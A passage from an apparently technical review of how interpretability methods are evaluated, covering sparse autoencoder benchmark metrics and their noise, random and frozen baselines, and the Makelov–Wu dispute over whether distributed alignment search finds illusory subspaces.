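| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At TPP's standard setting, the average score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010. The smallest reliable difference is therefore about 0.04, which is larger than the average score.

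Training also adds noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and calculated 34 scores for them. On nine of the scores, a different variant won for each seed. About 13 scores would show this if the winners were random, and Chanin doesn't treat the count as separate evidence. In his more informative calculation, the choice of variant clearly mattered more than chance would explain on only seven of the 34 scores. Four of the seven measure the SAE's basic behaviour, such as reconstruction error. The others were sae-probes at two settings and one of RAVEL's scores.

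Chanin also tracked four other SAEs over longer training runs. With N = 50 or more, TPP fell for all four during training, and SCR fell at its standard setting for two. Chanin's interpretation, that the scores are at fault, is the more likely one given how badly they followed true quality on the synthetic data. Still, a falling score can be accurate, because pressure towards sparsity can make some things worse, such as feature absorption.

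### Could the audit's own failures be artifacts?

The audit uses a ground-truth testbed to evaluate metrics, so it is open to all the same errors as using a testbed to evaluate methods. SCR and TPP may have failed because synthetic features differ from professions and genders. Chanin acknowledges that he used only one kind of synthetic model, and that a score that passes his checks could still be misleading on a language model.

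Chanin repeated the tests on three modified versions of the synthetic data. SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin argues that this difference is too large to be noise in the choice of tasks. But it is weak evidence that SCR depends on the data, because each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard deviation of 0.5 even when there is no relationship.

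Sparse probing was also less reliable on two of the modified versions. For features the SAEs had not learned, it should have little correlation with MCC. This held on the original data, but on those two versions the correlation was about 0.7. Chanin's explanation is that when these features fire often enough, the classifier can detect them through learned latents that fire at similar times. A negative control that works on one testbed may therefore fail on another.

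The case against TPP is the strongest because, besides the synthetic data, it includes evidence from a real language model, namely the noise and the decline during training. The case against SCR at its standard setting is weaker because its correlation on the main synthetic data was decent and its noise was moderate.

### Shuffled directions, unchanged scores

Chanin also made two degraded copies of a published Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents. In one, he shuffled the directions among the latents, so each latent fired exactly as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep the usual number of latents active.

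| Score | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling ruins the directions, but probing and interpretability scores don't change because they depend only on when latents fire. A high score on either is therefore no evidence that an SAE recovers the directions a model uses.

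SCR rejects both copies even though it has trouble with the oracle, so a metric can pass a negative control and still be untrustworthy. Chanin counts TPP as passing too, but the gap between 0.046 and 0.004 could be noise, because TPP's score for the original SAE had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

The random copy also shows the baseline for each metric. Here, an SAE that had learned nothing reached an accuracy of 0.74, so that score is not evidence of learning, even though guessing gives only 0.5.

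### What frozen baselines can and cannot show

Korznikov and colleagues built their negative controls into the training. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in the usual way and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, the latents' directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to fire.
- In the *frozen encoder* version, each latent has a random reading direction. The SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the directions it uses for reconstruction.
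- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, the directions start out random and may change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

In the reported results, baselines with random parts in place of learned ones score about as well as fully trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, measured with RAVEL. If random parts do as well as learned ones, these scores aren't evidence that an SAE has learned anything meaningful.

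However, each pair uses whichever baseline did best on that score. The full results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, are less even:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two SAE designs and three sets of activations, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases don't show that the baselines were as good. The frozen encoder's latents were also less interpretable, with only about 30 per cent scoring above 0.7.

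The soft-frozen version, which supplies the editing result, is also a poor stand-in for random directions. A direction w with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point w₀ has the form

w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to w₀. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random w₀ is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Training can therefore point u almost straight at the feature, which gives w a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can thus learn directions nearly thirty times better aligned with the true features than chance.

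Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature. The calculation is correct, but it shows only that these latents can't match features closely. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68. That limit still allows a similarity of about 0.31, fifteen times the typical random value.

When the directions really were fixed, editing fell from 0.72 to 0.55. The drop is larger than it looks, because the score averages how often the edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves the other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging 0.5. Causal editing therefore separates learned directions from random ones, at least at this layer, and Chanin's shuffled SAE supports that. At a later layer of the same model, the trained SAEs scored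 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51. All were about as good as doing nothing, so the comparison at that layer is weak evidence either way.

The probing result holds up better. The frozen decoder version learned when its latents should fire, and probing depends only on that, so its score of 0.69 is unsurprising. The frozen encoder reached 0.64 even though its latents respond to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance.

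They describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports only that criticism. The same criticism weakens their case for calling TopK's success on synthetic data an artifact, because that case relied on the Gemma scores.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues left the SAE intact and randomised the language model instead. Their January 2025 paper was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They retitled it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for publication at ICLR in 2026.

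Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each SAE, and they measured how well each description predicted which words would activate its latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word's usual representation, and the score fell almost to chance.

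The control shows that the score can tell structured activations from noise. But a random transformer's activations are not noise. It gives the word "small" the same initial representation every time, and random weights preserve much of the structure in their input. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …) = c₁(Wd₁) + c₂(Wd₂) + …

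which has the same features at the same strengths, along new directions. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with non-linear layers may preserve this structure too, or even strengthen it.

An SAE latent that fires on "small" in a random transformer is interpretable, and its description is correct. The high score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the model learned the feature. Saliency tests that randomise the network's weights had a similar problem, because a random network also responds to the only digit in the picture.

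The old title is about SAEs, and readers could easily take it to mean that SAEs find meaning where there is none. Korznikov and colleagues cite the first version as evidence that SAEs find spurious features. The new title focuses on metrics and makes clear that similar scores don't show that the SAEs learned similar things. The new text also states that SAEs on trained models may well find meaningful features.

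Heap and colleagues' data support the narrower claim. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. A latent that fires on a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four words has an entropy of 2 bits. In random transformers, latents mostly fired on one or a few words at every layer. In trained transformers, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents fired on many words and still had accurate descriptions. The average interpretability score does not show this difference.

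Entropy alone wouldn't work as a quality score, because the control with random inputs had consistently high entropy. The trained models differed in having latents with both high entropy and a good description. Even the new title is slightly too broad, since the scores did separate trained from random versions of the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

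Some of the similarity may come from how the descriptions are made. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that other researchers considered the original results valid but thought the description pipeline partly explained them. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that a latent may score badly because it is hard to interpret or because the language model described it poorly, and proposes scores that don't use descriptions.

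### A reference answer for a real model

Researchers can sometimes build a strong reference answer for a language model, even though there is no oracle. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had found that the model relies on three facts about a prompt: which name is the answer, which name appears twice, and which name comes first.

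For each possible value of each fact, they calculated a direction. The one for "the answer is Mary", for instance, is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. They then approximated each activation a as

a ≈ average + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where each u is the direction for that prompt's value. These directions use labels that an SAE never sees, so they give an idea of what a good score looks like.

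Makelov and colleagues tested separately whether a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) approximation preserved the model's behaviour, whether changing a few features could edit one fact, and whether features had the effects their descriptions implied. An SAE could do well without using the same directions as the reference. Some newer SAE designs, when trained on data from the task, edited facts about as well as the reference did.

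The reference also needs checking, because its quality depends on the choice of the three facts. Makelov and colleagues found that this choice mattered a great deal and that not every set of facts gave a good approximation, so they put the reference through all three tests before using it to judge any SAE. If it had failed one, they could not have told whether the problem was the test or the choice of facts.

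## A disputed verdict: whether subspace patching produces illusions

The reference answer for GPT-2 Small used averages over labelled prompts to find directions for facts the model relies on. One can instead search for a direction that changes the model's output in the right way when one intervenes on it. In 2023, three researchers reported that such a search can find directions the model does not normally use. The developers of the search method replied that there was nothing wrong with those directions. Both sides got nearly the same measurements, so they mostly disagree about what counts as a failure.

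### Patching along one direction

An ordinary interchange intervention replaces a component's whole activation. *Subspace patching* replaces only the part that lies along one or a few chosen directions. If a is the activation on the base input, s the activation on the source input, and v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

a + (v·s − v·a) v

The inner products v·s and v·a measure how far each activation extends along v. The patch gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. This works only if v has length 1.

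*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that the model might follow, with an intermediate variable such as "which name comes first". For each pair of inputs, the target answer is the algorithm's output on the base input when this variable is set to its value from the source input. The researcher patches the model along v, compares its answer with the target, and adjusts v by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the patched model gives the target answer.

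People often take a high score as evidence that the model stores the variable along v. This is the method claim in dispute.

### How a patch could work by the wrong route

For a patch along v to change the output as intended, the base and source must differ along v, and changes along v must be able to affect the output. A direction that really stores the variable has both properties. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that v can also get each property from a different, unrelated direction:

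v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Along the *causally disconnected* direction, activations change with the variable, but this variation doesn't affect later computation. Activations along the *dormant* direction could change the output, but they are about the same on every input of the task. Patching along either direction alone does almost nothing. If the base and source differ by d along the disconnected direction, patching along v, which weights the two directions equally, moves the activation by d/2 along each. This pushes the activation along the dormant direction to a value it doesn't normally take, and the output changes as if the patch had replaced the variable.

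A transformer's MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 activations and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on later computation. These dimensions form the matrix's *null space*, and the directions perpendicular to them form its *row space*.

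To test whether a patch depends on a disconnected direction, a researcher can split v into a null-space part and a row-space part, then patch along the row-space part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch did depend on such a direction, and Makelov and colleagues would suspect an illusion.

### A weak direction and a strong one

Makelov and colleagues tried this on the indirect object task, where GPT-2 Small has to name the person mentioned only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, which makes heads in later layers attend to it less, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for directions that encode name position in that MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template they had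 not used in training.

Besides accuracy, they measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, defined as the difference between the two names' scores. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one tends to make the model prefer the wrong name, as the patch is meant to do.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Interchange accuracy |
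|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Every direction in the residual stream is connected to something later, so for the last row they kept only the part that the three main receiving heads can read.

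The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when its null-space part is removed. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the receiving heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

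In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change caused by the patch to the real layer's output. The resulting direction had a stronger effect than the original. A layer can therefore have a working direction without having learned anything about the task, as long as it receives the name position from the residual stream and can write back to it. They expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

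They found the same pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the direction's null-space part eliminated the effect. They also showed that each such patch has nearly the same effect as some small edit to the layer's weights. This could explain why a popular method for editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store them.

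Makelov and colleagues presented the residual-stream direction as a success for DAS, and did not conclude that subspace patching is "intrinsically unfit for interpretability". They recommended searching where all the information has to pass through, such as the residual stream, and looking beyond the final output to check a direction's role.

### The objections to the experiments

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that a good method should be able to find them. They also argue that the apparent illusions come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated DAS.

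In the indirect object task, they see an accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 solves about 92 per cent of the prompts and their own earlier work with DAS reached accuracies around 85 per cent. A researcher who followed their practice would have rejected the MLP direction. They also consider the preference measure misleading because it can fall by about half without changing the model's answer, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

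That example is correct but far from what happened in the experiment. The average preference there was about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 for the correct name. Reducing it by 46.7 per cent leaves odds of about 6 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer rarely flips. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the position signal, so changing one component often doesn't flip the answer.

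Wu and colleagues' own results also show that low accuracy does not mean a component is irrelevant. They reran the task and got similar figures, about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They then applied DAS to individual attention heads in layer 8, and every head scored about 0 per cent. The two heads that earlier work had identified as carrying the position signal scored less than 20 per cent together. Wu and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across heads rather than absent. By the same reasoning, a score of 4 per cent can't by itself show that the MLP plays no part.

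Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS can pass this test with any direction that makes the model return the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues expect these directions to fail on other facts.

A direction that depends on a dormant route and also scores high on new inputs would mislead even someone who used DAS as its developers recommend. Neither experiment shows such a direction, because the indirect object experiment rarely changed the answer on new inputs, and the experiment on facts, which did change answers, used no new inputs.

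### The toy network by hand

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the row-space test also rejects directions that Makelov and colleagues accept. They illustrate it with a toy network from the original paper. The network copies its input x to the first and third of three hidden units and leaves the second at zero, so its hidden weights are (1, 0, 1). Its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is

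2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

Makelov and colleagues call the first unit disconnected and the second dormant, and say that the third carries the signal.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Patching along the accepted direction, (0, 0, 1), gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5.

The row space here is the line through the output weights, and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies on this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues put this vector directly into the patching formula. Its inner product with (4, 0, 4) is 0.8, so the patch adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), and the output is

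1 + 2 × 0.32 + 0.16 = 1.8

Only a fifth of the intended change is left, so the test seems to reject the accepted direction.

But (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the subspace this part spans, which requires scaling it to length 1 first. The scaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and its inner product with (4, 0, 4) is 4/√5. The patch then adds 4/5 × (0, 2, 1) = (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is

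1 + 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 5

The full effect is back. Repeating both calculations for the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives the second row of this table:

| Direction | Output after patching | Row-space part, unscaled | Row-space part, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that the original code scales both parts of the direction, and that this makes the illusory effect even larger. But scaling shrinks the gap between the full patch and the row-space patch from 3.2 to 0. They may have put the scaled vectors into their simplified formula for the gap, which would give 8. That formula assumes the two parts add up to v, which they no longer do after scaling. A gap of 8 would also mean an output of −3.

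The example therefore doesn't show that the test, as Makelov and colleagues define it, rejects a direction they accept. It also doesn't show that the test detects illusions, because the scaled version passes both directions. With only one output, the row space is a single line, so every direction that can affect the output has the same row-space part once scaled. Wu and colleagues are still right that a good direction can have a large null-space part, which has a length of 0.89 for (0, 0, 1).

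Nothing deeper about this network makes one direction real and the other illusory, either. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels for the three units are artificial. If we rotate the axes of the hidden space so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes an axis, that axis carries the signal, and we can choose the other two so that one is disconnected and the other dormant.

The test does work if the third unit is a skip connection that carries x past a layer containing only the first two units. Replacing the whole layer's activation with (5, 0) leaves the output at 1. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 within the layer changes the activation to (3, 2) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The layer's row space is now just the second unit, which is zero on both inputs, so patching along it leaves the output at 1. GPT-2's MLP shows roughly the same pattern.

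The network's arithmetic is the same in both readings. The verdict depends on whether a researcher may combine activations from a layer with those that bypass it. Makelov and colleagues think this isn't justified, because attention heads and MLP layers have played different roles in the circuits studied so far. That is a reasonable auxiliary assumption, but a patching experiment can't establish it.

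### The conference version

The original authors' closest thing to a published response is the conference version of their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Atticus Geiger, its third author, also co-wrote the reply, but the main text doesn't discuss it. The paper still uses the word "illusion" and still states that subspace patching is not intrinsically unfit, but the toy network is now in an appendix. The introduction now adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

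This moves towards Wu and colleagues' position, but overfitting can't explain everything. The MLP direction reduced the model's preference by 46.7 per cent on names and a template not used in training. In the 2023 version, Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on only two names, expecting it to find a working direction in every layer. The directions worked much better on the training data than on new data, but the effect was still strongest in layer 8 and its neighbours, so a layer's position in the circuit evidently matters too.

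### How much freedom the search should have

DAS allows only linear maps. It rotates the activations, replaces some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under some assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it.

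Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the indirect object task in language models with random weights. The score therefore fails a negative control, since a model that has learned nothing gets a perfect result. High interchange accuracy is not enough to show that a network follows an algorithm; one also has to justify the limits on the map.

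The result does not show that ordinary DAS is equally unreliable. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training, although it was sometimes higher. They see this as intuitive support for linear representations but say they can't turn it into a formal argument.

They also found that the non-linear map failed when the training and test sets had no names in common. This supports Wu and colleagues' call for tests on new examples. But the MLP direction in GPT-2 kept part of its effect on new names, so such a test won't always expose a dormant route.

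Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, looked at whether patched activations resemble any that the model produces naturally. For three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, the patched activations often did not. Grant and colleagues, who include Christopher Potts, another co-author of the reply, argue that the harm from this mismatch depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect later layers is harmless to a claim about the output, but it can undermine a claim about how the network computes that output.

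In the toy network, an input of 5 naturally produces the activations (5, 0, 5). Patching along the accepted direction gives (1, 0, 5), and patching along the other gives (3, 2, 1). Neither occurs naturally, and both produce the right output. But the second patch activates a unit that is otherwise always zero, so it is poor evidence about which units normally carry the signal. Measuring the distance from natural activations would not reveal this problem, because (1, 0, 5) is slightly further than (3, 2, 1) from the nearest natural one.

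### What "faithful" has to mean

Both groups agree on the main measurements and the mechanism. Patching along a direction in an MLP can change the output through a normally inactive route, and such directions are probably common. They also agree that DAS finds a useful direction for name position in the residual stream.

They disagree about what makes a direction faithful. If it only has to control the model's behaviour as the variable would, the MLP direction is a weak but real success. That is enough for some purposes, and Makelov and colleagues accept that activating a dormant route is not a flaw in a method for editing facts. If the model must normally use the direction to carry the variable, the patch is not enough evidence. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of a correct explanation. The MLP could also contain two directions that both carry the name position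 but cancel each other out, though they consider this less likely because the patch also works with random weights and exact cancellation in so many layers would be surprising.

They make a good case against the second, stronger claim for this MLP. Random weights do just as well, and anyone who says the layer has learned to represent name position along this direction has to explain why. The evidence doesn't extend to every direction with a null-space component, and it isn't a reason to distrust the residual-stream result.

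To settle whether the problem occurs even when DAS is used carefully, one could train DAS on many facts at once and test it on new ones, with and without the null-space part of each direction. If the full direction had high accuracy on new facts and its scaled row-space part had almost none, dormant routes could mislead even a careful user. If accuracy on new facts were low in both cases, the usual score would be enough to reject the directions found in the original experiment.

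For the indirect object task, one could patch several MLP layers together. Makelov and colleagues expect three components with effects like that of layer 8 to flip the answer reliably. One could also retrain the MLP direction with a penalty that Grant and colleagues used to keep patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without reducing interchange accuracy. If the MLP direction works only by pushing a dormant direction to unusual values, the penalty should reduce its effect much more than that of the residual-stream direction.

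## Running the follow-up experiment and deciding

A researcher who blames the testbed for a failure still needs evidence. If a property of the testbed caused the failure, changing only that property should make the failure disappear.

Before running the experiment, the researcher should calculate how much of the failure the suspected property could explain. In the invented compiled model, the SAE scored 0.62 on average over 14 directions, and the suspected cause was a latent that merged the two "x" directions. Merging gives each of them a cosine similarity of 0.71 instead of 1, which lowers the average by at most 2 × 0.29 / 14, or about 0.04, while the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is 0.38. Separating the two variables would therefore barely help, and the researcher should look for something that affects more of the directions, such as latents that merge each letter with its position.

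### Designing the experiment

The coloured-shapes data is a better candidate because the suspected property affects every feature in it. When every sample had both a colour and a shape, SAEs mostly learned colour-shape combinations. They did better, though not reliably, when 75 per cent of samples had only one feature. By the earlier calculation, the training penalty should start to favour the true features once about 59 per cent of samples contain a single feature.

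Two settings are too few to test this. The researcher could try 0, 20, 40, 50, 70, 80 and 90 per cent and see where the SAEs switch. A switch near 59 per cent would be strong evidence for the penalty explanation, because few other explanations predict a change at that point. A slow improvement with no switch would suggest that single-feature samples help in some other way.

The SAE should get the same number of penalty settings, random starting points and training samples at every step. If the researcher tries three settings on the original data and thirty on the altered data, a better score may come from the extra attempts. The settings themselves may still have to change. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how often features fire in SynthSAEBench, they scaled the target number of active latents in proportion. The old target would no longer have matched the data, which would have added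 a second problem.

Every step should also include a method known to work, to show that the task is still solvable. Here, a classifier trained on labels for each feature would show that the activations still contain the information. Running an SAE that starts from the four true directions would also help. If the penalty causes the failure, this SAE should drift away from those directions below 59 per cent and keep them above 59 per cent.

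Finally, the researcher should write down beforehand which result would count against the defence. For example, if SAEs still learn combinations when 90 per cent of samples contain only one feature, pairing is not the main cause. Otherwise, a defender can always say the change was too small.

Changing only one property is hard. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to reduce overlap, the SAEs also gained parameters, so they lengthened training from about 103 million samples to about 303 million to compensate. Their test of a deeper hierarchy doubled the number of levels below the root from three to six, but it also gave each feature two children instead of four. By my count, these changes together raise the number of features in trees from 10,880 to 16,256, out of 16,384 in total.

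A change in the scores could then have come from the depth, the smaller families or the loss of nearly all features outside the trees. The ranking of the designs stayed broadly the same, so not being able to separate these causes mattered little in this case.

### From results to verdicts

The verdict depends on what happens to the method's score and on whether the controls behave as they should.

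| Method's score after the change | Controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the level of a method known to work | Working method passes, broken method fails | Testbed artifact |
| Stays low | Working method passes, broken method fails | This property is not the cause; a genuine method failure if the other assumptions hold |
| Rises partway and levels off | Working method passes, broken method fails | Partly an artifact; the rest needs its own explanation |
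| Rises | Broken method's score rises just as much | No verdict, because the test has become too lenient |
| Stays low | Working method fails too | No verdict, because the task or the score may be at fault |
| Rises with more tuning, before any change to the testbed | Working method passes, broken method fails | The original run was at fault |

The published results on coloured shapes look like partial recovery, so pairing probably explains part of the failure. The penalty can't explain the rest, because at 75 per cent it favours the true features. Training may have got stuck, and more random starts would test this. If one start in ten finds the true features and also has the lowest loss, a user can pick out that run without knowing the true features, so the problem was how people ran the SAE. If almost every start gets stuck, the failure counts against the method, because nobody studying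 a real model has the true directions to start from.

### When failing an easy test rules out harder ones

Some testbed builders draw a stronger conclusion from a failure. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis" and say that if a method can't find accurate circuits there, it won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "lower-bound test". Both groups argue that a method that fails an easy test will also fail a harder one.

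Failure on a testbed implies failure on the real model only if the testbed is at least as easy in every respect the method depends on. A smaller testbed may still be harder in one of those respects, just as someone who can't read a postcard in Hungarian may have no trouble with a long novel in English.

A simple model can still be an unsuitable test, and ACDC is a clear example. When it used corrupted inputs, it scored 0.200 on a compiled model that reverses a list and 0.982 on a trained model that completes Python documentation. The compiled model was far simpler, but it probably relied on constant signals that this version of ACDC can't detect. InterpBench may have a similar problem. Its circuits are simple, but its models' small gradients may handicap some methods, and the models have too few features for a fair test of SAEs.

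SynthSAEBench is easier than a language model in one important respect, because its features are directions by construction. It isn't clearly easier in overlap. For N random directions in D dimensions, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is roughly

√(2 ln N / D)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso print this formula without the 2, but their figures fit only if it is included. The number of features has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features in 768 dimensions give an overlap between neighbours of about 0.16, close to the 0.15 the paper reports. Ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions would give only 0.10, so a large language model could have far more features and still less overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider their setting comparable to a billion features in a model with about 2,000 dimensions. That is a reasonable target,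 but not a lower bound on the difficulty of larger models.

A single change can make a test easier in one way and harder in another. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more between samples, every SAE design learned better directions but became worse at detecting when features were active. They suggest that strong activations make a direction easier to identify, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

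The argument does hold for feature absorption. The incentive to switch the "dog" latent off for golden retrievers depends only on the penalty and on one feature always accompanying the other, so overlap, noise and thousands of other features would not remove it. An SAE trained with the same penalty should therefore show absorption wherever a real model's features are nested as strictly, and Chanin and colleagues found it in SAEs trained on language models.

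Researchers also disagree about how much superposition real models have. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for it. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data. If Cammarata is right about networks in general, testbeds with heavy superposition may be harder than real models.

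This wouldn't remove all overlap, though. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons that write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular to one another, even if each neuron has a clear function.

### Losing to simple baselines

Since 2025, researchers have also tested SAEs on practical tasks. These tests avoid the objection that the model is artificial, but they depend on another assumption, that an SAE with the right features would do well on the task.

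In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing, which means training a classifier to read a property of a text from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each dataset, they chose the classifier with the best validation score, first from five standard methods and then from the same methods plus classifiers that used SAE latents. Comparing the two results measures what SAEs add for someone who already has the standard methods.

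With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new examples fell slightly. SAEs didn't help on average when data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They also often generalised worse to altered texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the texts were translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

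An apparent success can shrink when the baseline gets the same change as the method. Kantamneni and colleagues first gave their SAE classifiers only the last position in each text. When they let the classifiers use every position, the share of datasets on which the classifiers beat the baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could also use every position. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60, so both the rise and the fall seem to depend on a handful of datasets.

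Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. Ordinary linear classifiers detected harmful intent in users' messages almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of message. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE latents fitted the training data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

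*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested *steering*, changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

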